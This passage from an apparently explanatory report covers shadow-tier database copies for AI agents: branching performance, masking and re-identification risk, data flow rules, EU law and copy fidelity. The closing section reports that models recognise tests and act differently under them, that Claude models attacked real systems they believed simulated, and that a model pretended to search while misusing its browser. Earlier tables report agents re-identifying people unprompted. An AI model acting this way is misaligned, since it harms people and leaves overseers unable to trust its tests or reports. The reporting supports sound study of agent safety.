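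Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) reported why the range reads were slow. Dolt's planning software failed to use an index that would have led straight to the right rows, so each query read all 150,000 rows of the table. After a repair, the typical time fell from 1,032 ms to 1.58 ms, within about 5% of ordinary PostgreSQL. The Columbia group had blamed Dolt's storage design, in which each read has to work through a tree of data, but at least for range reads, most of the delay came from an ordinary software defect.

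The join in the simulation workload improved less. It went from 44.5 seconds to 4.0 seconds, but PostgreSQL took 0.2 seconds, so Dolt is still about 18 times slower. DoltHub attributes much of the remaining gap to how Dolt reads from disk and to the fact that PostgreSQL can divide a join among several processors. DoltHub didn't report a new run of the tree search. To finish 1,000 steps in two hours, Dolt would have to average about six times its earlier speed. These repairs may have made it that fast, but the tree search uses a different join.

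In September 2026, Gou and colleagues published results for Git4Data on workloads from the same benchmark. When they made the database ten times larger, software development and data cleaning took at most 3.2 times as long, and the tree search still finished in under 40 seconds. But these runs used five agents with 20 steps each, so their tree search had 100 steps instead of 1,000. They also launched 1,000 agents at once for the simulation, where creating the branches added very little overhead and the main limit was the computing power and disk access that the agents shared. Faster branching alone therefore won't remove the need for substantial computing resources when thousands of experiments run at once, since each one still has to run its queries.

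### A few branches or thousands

Most current tasks need only a few branches. The invoice cleanup might use one branch, or five if the agent compares several rules, and even the search for a faulty transaction needs about ten. All fit within Neon's limit of 20. A delay of a few seconds when a branch starts hardly matters in a task that lasts several minutes. DAPLab acknowledges that today's production workloads don't yet fully strain these databases, and that many agents still work sequentially, as a person would. It designed BranchBench to anticipate future demand.

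According to Neon, agents already create 20 times as many branches as people and perform 50 times as many rollbacks, which is two and a half times as many rollbacks per branch. But Liu and colleagues give no totals. If a developer creates two branches a week, 20 times as many is 40 a week, far short of thousands at once. The rollback figure may be more useful to a company choosing a tool, because it suggests that the speed of returning to an earlier state matters at least as much as the speed of creating a branch.

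Ang and colleagues conclude that Neon suits a few branches with demanding queries, and Dolt suits many branches with light ones. Neon is therefore the better fit for an agent that repeatedly scans ten million invoices, and Dolt for one that tries hundreds of small corrections and checks a few rows after each.

Searches that keep hundreds of states live and run heavy queries on all of them remain difficult, but they may become more common because exploration can greatly improve results. Ang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which tree search raised an agent's success on terminal tasks from 3.4% to 30.6%. For now, a company that wants to run such a search over its billing data could keep fewer branches live by deleting weak candidates early, or test ideas on a small sample of invoices and open a full branch only for the best few.

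## Whether masking protects the people in the data

Masking is meant to hide customers' details, which catching every write does not do. But if masking replaces the names and leaves the postcodes, dates and amounts, somebody may still be able to re-identify a customer, that is, link a masked record back to a specific person.

### What each method keeps and loses

Companies usually combine several masking methods, because each one preserves something different:

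| Method | What the company does | What survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Deletes the value or overwrites it with a marker | Only the fact that there was a value | Breaks software that expects a valid or unique value |
| Substitution | Replaces a real name with an invented one | A realistic format | Any list that pairs real names with invented ones needs protection |
| Shuffling | Moves real values to different rows | The column's total and its frequencies | Loses the relations between columns; rare values remain recognisable |
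| Keyed tokens | Computes a code from each value and a secret key | Whether two values are the same | Frequencies remain, and anyone with the key can test guesses |
| Format-preserving encryption | Encrypts a value into another of the same length and type | The format, and whether two values are the same | Anyone with the key can recover the original |
| Generalisation | Replaces a value with a broader category | Rough comparisons | Loses detail; a small category can still identify someone |
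| Added noise | Changes numbers or dates by random amounts | Averages over many rows | Breaks exact matches; approximate values can still identify someone |

If the company made its tokens with a well-known function and no key, anybody could run all ten million possible customer numbers through the function in seconds and see which number produces which token. With a key, only someone who holds it can do this.

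The invoice cleanup limits which masking methods the company can use. If the company adds separate noise to two copies of a £120 invoice, they might become £118 and £123, and the agent can't tell that they match. If it generalises dates to months, two genuine purchases in March look like an invoice and its copy. So the company will probably leave amounts and dates exact, although these can identify a customer too.

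### Masking five customers and their invoices

Suppose the billing database also records birth years. The company replaces customer numbers with keyed tokens, because the real numbers appear on letters and receipts. It substitutes the names and generalises the postcodes and birth years:

| Customer number → token | Name → substitute | Postcode → district | Birth year → decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 → C-58F2 | Anna Reid → Lena Fox | LS6 3AB → LS6 | 1984 → 1980s |
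| 8 → C-A914 | Tom Hale → Mark Dunn | LS6 1QT → LS6 | 1987 → 1980s |
| 9 → C-07BC | Priya Nair → Sara Holt | LS6 2DF → LS6 | 1981 → 1980s |
| 10 → C-E36D | Owen Price → Ian Webb | YO1 7HH → YO1 | 1952 → 1950s |
| 11 → C-4D70 | Ruth Cole → Joan Tate | YO1 9PW → YO1 | 1958 → 1950s |

The company keeps the real invoice numbers, so that it can later apply the agent's deletions in production. In the invoice table, it changes only the customer numbers:

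| Invoice | Customer number → token | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 7 → C-58F2 | £120 | 3 March |
| 1042 | 7 → C-58F2 | £120 | 3 March |
| 1043 | 9 → C-07BC | £80 | 4 March |
| 1044 | 8 → C-A914 | £45 | 5 March |
| 1045 | 10 → C-E36D | £310 | 9 March |
| 1046 | 11 → C-4D70 | £60 | 9 March |
| 1047 | 7 → C-58F2 | £35 | 12 March |

Each customer has the same token in both tables, so the agent can still join the tables and find every invoice for "Lena Fox". It can also see that invoices 1041 and 1042 have the same customer, amount and date. If the company had generated a new random token for every row, the two invoices would seem to belong to different customers and the agent would miss the duplicate.

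Consistent tokens also preserve how often each customer appears. C-58F2 has three of the seven invoices, more than any other customer. Someone who knows that Anna Reid orders more often than anyone else can guess without the key that C-58F2 is her. A new key for each session would stop people from using the tokens to track a customer across sessions, but the frequencies within each session would remain.

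### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

Postcode and birth year are quasi-identifiers, fields that name nobody on their own but can identify a person when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

A common measure of this risk is k-anonymity. To calculate it, the company sorts the rows into groups that share the same values in every quasi-identifier. If the groups have n₁, n₂, …, nₘ people, then:

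k = min(n₁, n₂, …, nₘ)

Before generalisation, all five customers have different postcodes and birth years, so there are five groups of one and k = 1. Afterwards, three customers share LS6 and the 1980s, and two share YO1 and the 1950s, so k = min(3, 2) = 2. Somebody who knows only Ruth Cole's postcode and birth year can narrow her down to two rows but can't tell which is hers.

A k of 2 is low. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) cites a US federal committee's standard of three for public reports. The company could reach k = 5 by replacing both districts with "Yorkshire" and both decades with "1950s to 1980s", but that would make the two columns nearly useless.

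Even a high k can leave people exposed. If both customers in the YO1 group have overdue accounts, anyone who knows that Ruth Cole is in the group learns that her account is overdue, without working out which row is hers.

This calculation ignores the invoices, which is a more serious problem for the billing database. Somebody who knows that Ruth Cole paid £60 on 9 March can find her token from that fact alone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, would count the invoices too. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) says a person's record includes every value known to relate to them, even if the values are in several rows. By that definition each of the five customers has a unique record, so k is 1 again.

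Histories of this kind are very distinctive. Lermen and colleagues also cite research on mobile phone data in which knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people. Generalising postcodes therefore does little to protect customers if the company also gives the agent each customer's exact purchases.

### What masking rules miss

Masking rules usually apply to particular columns, as in Neon, so a column that nobody thought of keeps its real values. Personal details and secrets also turn up in places that column rules don't cover well:

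- **Free text.** A clerk might write "Mrs Reid rang, send the refund to her daughter" in an invoice's comment field.
- **Logs.** The billing software may record every command it runs, including the real email addresses in those commands.
- **Attachments.** A PDF of an invoice shows the customer's name and address even if the database row doesn't.
- **Configuration.** A settings file may contain production passwords or the masking key itself, which would let the agent decrypt values or test guesses about tokens.

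A safer default is to hide every column until somebody approves it. If a developer later adds a column for phone numbers, the agent can't read it until the company has considered how to mask it. The company can apply the same principle to files by copying only those needed for the task.

Free text is the hardest data to mask, because a description can identify someone even without a name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 in which scientists discussed published research, and used AI agents with web search to link six to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to releasing the raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional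 courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists from the same interviews, though they couldn't confirm the matches with certainty. They could check the answers in a larger test of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, because the users' profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, an agent with web access identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous users to be harder to identify.

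The risk also depends on the amount and variety of the text. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across different film communities, their system matched only 2.8% of them when it was set so that 99% of its matches were correct. Most invoice comments are short and say little about a customer's life, so they probably carry less risk than an interview. But a comment about an unusual job for a small business could easily identify its owner.

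### How well agents match records to people

Tables of numbers can also identify people. Netflix once published a set of film ratings without names. Researchers showed in 2008 that such ratings could identify people, but they had to design a matching method for the purpose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a general-purpose agent given the Netflix ratings can do the same from plain instructions.

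The experiment used the anonymous rating histories of 1,000 randomly chosen users. The agent had to find a particular person's history among them, given two to eight of that person's ratings with deliberate errors. Each rating had a 50% chance of being one star off, and the dates could be wrong by up to three weeks. The agent could write and run programs but had no web access.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
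|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 clearly beat the older method only when given two ratings. Claude 4.5 was slightly worse there, though its results varied widely across the three random samples. With four or more ratings, every method succeeded more than 90% of the time. Most of the risk therefore comes from the data. The main change is that an attacker no longer needs a specialist to design the matching method.

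The percentages don't transfer directly to a billing database. The right person was always among the 1,000 candidates, whereas a company may have millions of customers, and an attacker may not know whether a particular person is one of them. But an exact invoice amount is much more distinctive than a rating from one to five stars.

### Linking people when nobody asks

An agent may also re-identify someone while doing ordinary work. Ko and colleagues built pairs of tables with ten records each. One table identified its people, for example by customer number, and the other didn't. Exactly one person appeared in both. In the harmless version, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In another version, the user named a customer and asked the agent to find that person in the anonymous table.

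They ran each version with and without a system prompt that told the agent to protect privacy. The table shows how often the agent linked the right person and how well it did the task:

| Request | Model | Linked the person: without → with privacy prompt | Task score: without → with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Harmless question | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
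| Harmless question | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a named customer | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Find a named customer | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a named customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The prompt prevented most of the linking on harmless questions and lowered task scores by only 0.05 to 0.10. Claude 4.5's scores fell much more when the user named a customer, because the model also refused legitimate parts of the work.

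The rates without the prompt were high partly because every task required the agent to compare the two tables, and with only ten records in each, the shared person was easy to spot. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The prompt is only a written instruction, so a company shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Agents without web access

Ko and colleagues gave the agents in the film and table tests the second set of data, so those agents needed no web access. In their other tests, the researchers let agents search the web for comparison data. An agent given 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006 identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. An agent given 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked identified one person. Those conversations came from a group of no more than 12 people. Without web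 access, an agent would have had little to compare these records with.

Blocking the web therefore helps protect a shadow tier, but the company also has to check what else the agent can read. Suppose the billing agent must not delete paid invoices, so someone gives it an export from the company's bank. The export lists a payment of £60 from R. Cole on 9 March. When the agent matches payments to invoices, as the employee asked, it also identifies C-4D70 as R. Cole. The company should mask the bank export with the same tokens before giving it to the agent.

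Blocking the agent's web access also doesn't protect masked rows that an outside model provider keeps, because anyone who later obtains those rows can compare them with other data.

### What two permitted totals can reveal

If some data are too sensitive to show row by row even after masking, a company may let the agent ask only for totals, and might require each total to cover at least ten people. This doesn't always protect individuals. If two permitted totals cover groups that differ by only one person, subtracting one total from the other reveals that person's value.

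Suppose a department of 12 employees has expenses of £48,200. The agent then asks for the total without one of them, and the answer is £45,900. Both totals cover more than ten people, but subtracting one from the other reveals the employee's expenses:

48,200 − 45,900 = 2,300

This is inference by differencing. Ang and colleagues use a similar case to argue that a company has to judge an agent's whole sequence of queries, because each query may be acceptable on its own.

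Differencing can also happen by accident. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. An agent that reads many reports for a single task is quite likely to come across such a pair.

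One defence is to add noise to the totals. If each total in the expenses example could be off by up to £1,000 either way, the employee's expenses could be anything from £300 to £4,300. But an agent could average the noise away by repeating a query many times, so the system should return the same noisy answer each time or limit the number of queries.

### Rules on how results may be derived

To address these problems, the Columbia group proposes data flow control, a system of rules on what an agent may derive from data. Summers and Wu built Passant, a program that applies such rules by rewriting each query before it reaches the database.

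For example, the billing company could require every result from the invoice table to combine at least three customers. If the agent asks for the total in each postcode district, the process is:

1. Passant adds a column to the query that counts the different customers behind each total.
2. The database calculates £400 for LS6, from three customers, and £370 for YO1, from two.
3. The rewritten query removes the YO1 row, because two customers are too few.
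4. It then removes the extra column, and the agent receives only the £400 for LS6.

The threshold applies k-anonymity as a rule on query results. Other rules can prevent an agent from combining two tables that it is allowed to read separately. Summers and Wu give the example of a hospital that lets a doctor see customer profiles and health records but forbids joining them unless the patient has consented. A similar rule could stop the billing agent from joining masked customer data with the bank's list of names.

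The checks add very little time. When Summers and Wu tested Passant with a standard set of business queries on five database systems, queries with a rule took no longer on average than queries without one. In detailed tests on one of the systems, the added time stayed below 10% for all but one query. Earlier methods were much slower because they recorded the full origin of each result, whereas Passant calculates only what the rule needs.

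An alternative is to ask a language model whether a query breaks a rule. Ang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 queries and very simple rules, such as a limit on an average quantity. The models took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per check and scored only 0.4 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught and has a maximum of 1. But the models received only the query, the rule and the first 100 rows of the result, so they may have had too little information to calculate the average.

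Models did better when the request contained everything they needed. In another test, Summers and Wu asked GPT-5.2 to judge 1,000 updates that each changed a record's status. Like Passant, it allowed the valid changes and blocked the invalid ones, but it took about 100 times as long. A company has little reason to use a model for rules it can state exactly. A model may still help with vaguer questions, such as whether a receipt is for a meal, and Passant can call one as part of a rule.

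Passant doesn't yet stop differencing, because it checks each query separately. In the billing example, the agent could ask for the total over all five customers (£770), which the rule allows, and then subtract the £400 for LS6 to recover the £370 that Passant had removed. An older system called DataLawyer can apply rules that depend on earlier queries, but Summers and Wu report that it more than doubles the time every query takes.

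The rules also apply only inside the database. If the agent loads two tables into a Python program and joins them there, Passant can't intervene. Extending the rules to files, prompts and other tools remains a research goal for Ang and colleagues. For now, data flow control is a useful addition to masking for an agent that works mainly through database queries, but a company that wants to keep individual figures secret still has to limit which totals the agent can request.

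### How EU law treats masked data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* page distinguishes two kinds of masking. Pseudonymisation makes it harder to link data to a person but doesn't aim to remove the link completely. Anonymisation removes the link, so the GDPR no longer applies to the result.

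Most masked billing data fall into the first group. The EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, issued in January 2025, treat data as personal if somebody could use additional information to attribute them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines* (2025). The billing company has that information because it keeps the original database and the masking key, so the masked branch is personal data in the company's hands.

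In *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 case about coded comments that an EU banking agency had sent to a consultancy, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal for everyone. The National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that such data may fall outside data protection law for an outside recipient that has no realistic means of identifying the people.

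Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a company largely cannot rely on this to send masked invoices to an outside AI provider. If a provider handles data on another company's behalf, the EDPB assesses the data from that company's point of view. In its example, an online retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency as well. A provider that runs a model on the billing company's instructions would be in the same position as the agency. Only a recipient that decides for itself why and how to use the data can rely on its own inability to identify anyone.

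The ruling also limits what a company can leave out of its privacy notice. A company that collects data directly from people must tell them who will receive the data. The court held that this duty depends on whether the data are personal for the company at the time of collection, so the billing company may have to mention the AI provider even if the provider could never identify a customer.

Under the EDPB's draft, masked data are anonymous if they contain no unique combination of values for any one person, cannot be linked to other data about the same person, and do not allow specific conclusions about an individual. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis, and may still be anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice.

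The draft also requires the protection to work for everyone in the dataset, so one customer with an unmistakable invoice can make the whole dataset personal unless the billing company separates that customer's data from the rest. A contract that forbids the provider to re-identify people doesn't count as a legal prohibition, though it can supplement technical measures. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and it recommends that companies reassess anonymised data periodically. The guidelines are not final, and the EDPB accepted comments on them until 30 October 2026.

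EU lawmakers are considering a European Commission proposal to change the GDPR. Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, information would not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement, issued with the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change, arguing that it would significantly narrow the definition of personal data.

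The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. An earlier compromise text had already dropped the Commission's definition, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that a new explanatory passage in that text could still encourage companies to treat pseudonymised data as outside the law.

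The Council still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the existing definition continued to apply. Until that changes, a company in the EU should treat a masked branch as personal data. It needs a suitable contract with any outside provider that runs the model, and it should delete the branch and any copies the provider keeps once nobody needs them.

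## Whether the copy behaves enough like production

Masking changes the data an agent reads, and a branch doesn't pick up changes made in production after the company creates it. An agent can therefore succeed in a shadow tier and still fail on the live system. Fidelity is how closely the copy behaves like production for a given task. A branch may be accurate enough for finding duplicate invoices but useless for finding out why the billing system freezes every Monday morning.

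### What a masked branch supplies

| Kind of fidelity | Does a masked branch supply it? | How a gap could mislead the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and software version | The schema, as it was when the branch began; the billing software needs its own copy | A later update renames a column, so the agent's script fails in production |
| Data values and their distribution | Mostly, but masked columns differ | Two customers called Anna Reid get different invented names, so the agent never has to tell them apart |
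| Volume | Yes, unless the company copies only a sample | A query that is fast on a sample takes hours on ten million invoices |
| Simultaneous load | No | A deletion that is instant on the branch has to wait for clerks' edits in production |
| Permissions | Partly | The agent can delete any invoice on its branch, but the account that later applies the deletions can't |
| Connected services | No | The branch can't show whether the payment provider would accept a refund |

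Volume and distribution matter most when an agent has to speed up a slow query. A database plans each query, including the order in which it joins the tables, based on statistics such as the number of different values in each column. If these statistics are misleading in a synthetic database, the plan may differ, and a query that takes hours in production may finish in seconds on the copy.

*DBRepro* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests five data generators on 35 standard queries. With data from the best two, the database joined the tables in the original order for 31 queries. The weakest achieved this for only 10, partly because it doesn't support some kinds of query. The researchers' own generator, also called DBRepro, starts from production's statistics and adjusts the synthetic data until each step of the recorded slow queries returns about the right number of rows. On a production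 database of nearly 1 TB, it reproduced the plans of all six slow queries they tried.

DBRepro reads only statistics, queries and recorded plans, not table rows. This supports the case for full separation, because an engineer can study a slow query without copying the customer table. But database statistics often list the most common values in a column, and a query may contain a customer's name, so the company still has to check both before they leave production. A copy that reproduces production's query speed also may not contain realistic duplicate records.

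### Eight incidents in a live messaging system

Realistic data are not enough when a fault arises from several programs acting at once. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed the coding agent Claude Code as it diagnosed eight database incidents in ten days at an unnamed technology company whose system sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. Pinto compared the transcripts of 27 sessions, in which the agent made about 3,000 tool calls, with the code's change history.

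In development, the agent could read all the code and run tests against a local database. In production, it could search some of the logs, but a person had to run each of its database queries through a read-only connection. A lock might disappear while the agent waited.

| Incident | Did it depend on simultaneous activity? | First attempt | What the agent lacked or got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers ran out of memory | No | Stopped the crashes but left the cause in place | Nothing |
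| Messages entered the queue too early | No | Correct | Nothing |
| A campaign vanished from a screen | No | Correct | Nothing |
| A program waited for its own lock | Yes | Wrong | No live view of locks |
| A lock stayed in place | Yes | Wrong | No live view of locks; misread the code |
| Messages went out slowly | Yes | Wrong | No live throughput figures; overlooked a setting |
| Rows disappeared before an update | Yes | Wrong | No clear sign of which environment it was in; pursued an old problem |
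| A retry after a deadlock undid other work | Yes | Wrong | No full deadlock report; misunderstood what a rollback undoes |

A deadlock occurs when two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs.

The slow messages took the longest to explain. Over about a week, the agent proposed and abandoned six causes:

1. It suspected the checks before each message, but these took 0.34 seconds per 100 rows, far too little to explain the delay.
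2. It blamed the interval at which the scheduler ran, but changing the interval made no difference.
3. It suspected the limit of three batches per pass, but the system was using only two.
4. It wondered whether some messages were ineligible and stuck, but the campaigns were finishing with none left to send.
5. It suspected a cap on volume, but no active campaign had one.
6. It shortened the waiting period for abandoned messages, then reversed the change when sending didn't speed up.

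The real cause was a job that retried unfinished work and handled at most five campaign runs per cycle, which was too few when many campaigns were emptying their queues at once. Raising the limit to eight solved the problem.

A masked branch of this database would have contained the campaigns and their queued messages. But the job would not have reached its limit unless somebody also made many campaigns run at once, so the agent could have tested all six ideas without seeing the fault.

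However, the agent could have read the limit in a settings file at any time. In four of the five incidents that involved simultaneous activity, the agent could have found evidence against its wrong guess. Pinto concludes that missing access limited the agent more than its reasoning did. The incidents support a weaker claim, that missing access contributed to all of them but was enough to explain only one. An open model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the model calls, and Pinto didn't track which model made which guess, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

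The study covers one system and one team. Its only author directed the agent as part of his job and later classified the incidents alone. The study made no controlled comparison with the same agent handling the same incidents with better access, so it can't show that missing access caused the wrong guesses. The software also began as AI-written code with inherited defects, and may have had more faults of this kind than usual.

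### Giving the agent evidence from production

Pinto proposes three tools that would supply the missing evidence without giving the agent permission to change anything. They suit different positions:

- **An audited, read-only interface** would let the agent ask the live database which command holds a lock, what plan a query uses or what a row contains. This supports working on live systems, and strict full separation rules it out. A shadow tier could allow it as a narrow exception, but the company would have to mask the rows and query texts it returns.
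- **A recorder** would save every wait for a lock and every complete deadlock report. In the deadlock incident, the database server's log contained the full report, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut it short. A company could copy such recordings into a shadow tier after masking them, so the agent would need no live connection.
- **A replay harness** would repeat production's traffic against a copy, so that the same programs compete for the same rows. This supports the shadow tier most directly, because the agent could reproduce the fault and test a repair. Advocates of full separation could replay invented traffic, but somebody would first have to know which combination of events to invent.

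Held effects wouldn't solve the whole problem either. If the billing system stores the agent's deletions until the end of the task, they don't lock the live invoices while the agent works. So the agent can see the clerks' activity, but it can't see whether its deletions would deadlock with an incoming payment.

### Scoring an agent by the rows it changes

When a task doesn't depend on other activity, a company can compare the agent's changes with a correct set. Roy and Hölzel did this in Plane with 20 workflows, such as finding certain bugs and assigning them to a person. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out each workflow to create a reference, which Roy and Hölzel then checked. Five other models attempted every workflow twice, always from the same starting state.

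Each changed row is matched if it appears in both sessions, missing if it appears only in the reference, and extra if it appears only in the agent's session. The score is:

structure = matched ÷ (matched + missing + extra)

overall = 0.5 × structure + 0.5 × content

The content score is the average similarity between the fields of matched rows, from 0 to 1. Suppose the billing database has 200 duplicate invoices, and the agent deletes 190 of them along with 10 genuine ones. The structure score is 190 ÷ (190 + 10 + 10) ≈ 0.90. If the matched rows agree in every field, the overall score is about 0.95. This is high even though the agent destroyed 10 genuine records, so a company should check the extra rows separately instead of relying on the overall score.

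One workflow in Plane involved adding a new label to a project's campaign tasks and making a few related updates. The reference needed only five operations, but in that session Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 47 rows that the reference did not. A test that checked only for the new label would have missed those extra changes.

The scores also exposed a problem with the tools. Plane calls its tasks "work items", but the instructions called them "issues", and some models searched for tools under the wrong name and gave up. GPT-4.1 made only 16% of the required changes, although 92% of the changes it did make were correct. Roy and Hölzel added the word "issue" to the tool descriptions and ran every workflow once more:

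| Model | Average score in the first two runs | Score after the wording change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 |

GPT-4.1 gained 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not a 47% improvement. The new wording didn't stop Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from making unrequested changes.

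This is good evidence for testing agents in the company's own application, because a generic test would not have used Plane's vocabulary. It is weaker evidence for copying production data, because Roy and Hölzel found both problems with only 63 invented work items in Plane. Their scoring also excludes reads, so an agent could look through every customer's records without losing a point.

### What masking does to an agent's success

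The ideal experiment would give the same agent the same task on masked and unmasked copies of one database, but the closest measurements come from other tasks. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on eleven sets of text problems, replacing names, places and other details with consistent labels such as "LOC-1". Most scores fell by a few points, but on a task that required combining facts from several documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32.

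The masking method also affected the results. On a set of reasoning problems, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with consistent labels, 0.58 with broad categories and 0.52 with redaction. Telling the model about the masking made no clear difference.

These losses are probably larger than those from a carefully masked billing database, because the software also masked details that don't identify anyone. It replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with labels in a question about solar eclipses, and hid two exchange rates in a question about which currency had gained value. Hiding invoice amounts would cause the same problem, but replacing Anna Reid with Lena Fox in every row should cause much less trouble.

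Masking a database's structure is riskier. *MaskSQL* (2025) describes a system that replaces sensitive words with abstract symbols before a model writes a database query. The system's accuracy was about 20 points below that of the best method that sent the model unmasked text. A shadow tier can avoid much of this loss by masking rows but not table and column names.

Masked or synthetic data can also make a task too easy by removing awkward cases. In tau-bench, a widely used test of agents handling a shop's customer service, no two customers share a name and postcode. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and postcode to each of 87 tasks. The shop's search tool returns only the first match. When that was the added customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations and completed 10% of the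 tasks, compared with 65% before the addition. Two of the newest models, which the researchers tested on fewer tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

Masking could remove this danger from the branch or create it where production has none. If the company gives every customer a different invented name, customers who share a name in production no longer share one in the branch. If it draws names from a short list, the branch will have namesakes that production doesn't. The company can avoid both problems by giving customers with the same real name the same substitute, though this also reveals which names are common.

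The copy's search tools also need to return results in the same way as production's. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel a reservation when two fitted the description. When the search showed one and reported that there were two, 36 earlier models cancelled the one shown in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the search listed both. The newest models cancelled neither reservation in either case. But when the search showed one and didn't mention the other, they cancelled the one shown in at least 93% of runs, so a stronger model doesn't make up for a tool that leaves out information.

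### Whether agents behave differently under test

An agent may also recognise a copy as a test. Customer codes such as C-58F2, or an invoice table that never gains a row, could suggest that the data aren't live. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might then behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Models recognise most ordinary tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each record of its own work came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

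It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports that, for all six models it covers, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. A company therefore can't rule out the problem by searching an agent's reasoning for the word "test".

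Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four security incidents gives a serious example of recklessness in a supposed simulation. The instructions for several exercises told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

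Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the rates are weak evidence of how a billing agent would behave. But an agent told that a branch is disposable may act more boldly there than in production, which would make any overlooked connection to production more dangerous.

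More realistic tests can predict behaviour better. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply, which no user received. They used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were rough, with most falling within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

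The largest forecasting error was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and production, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

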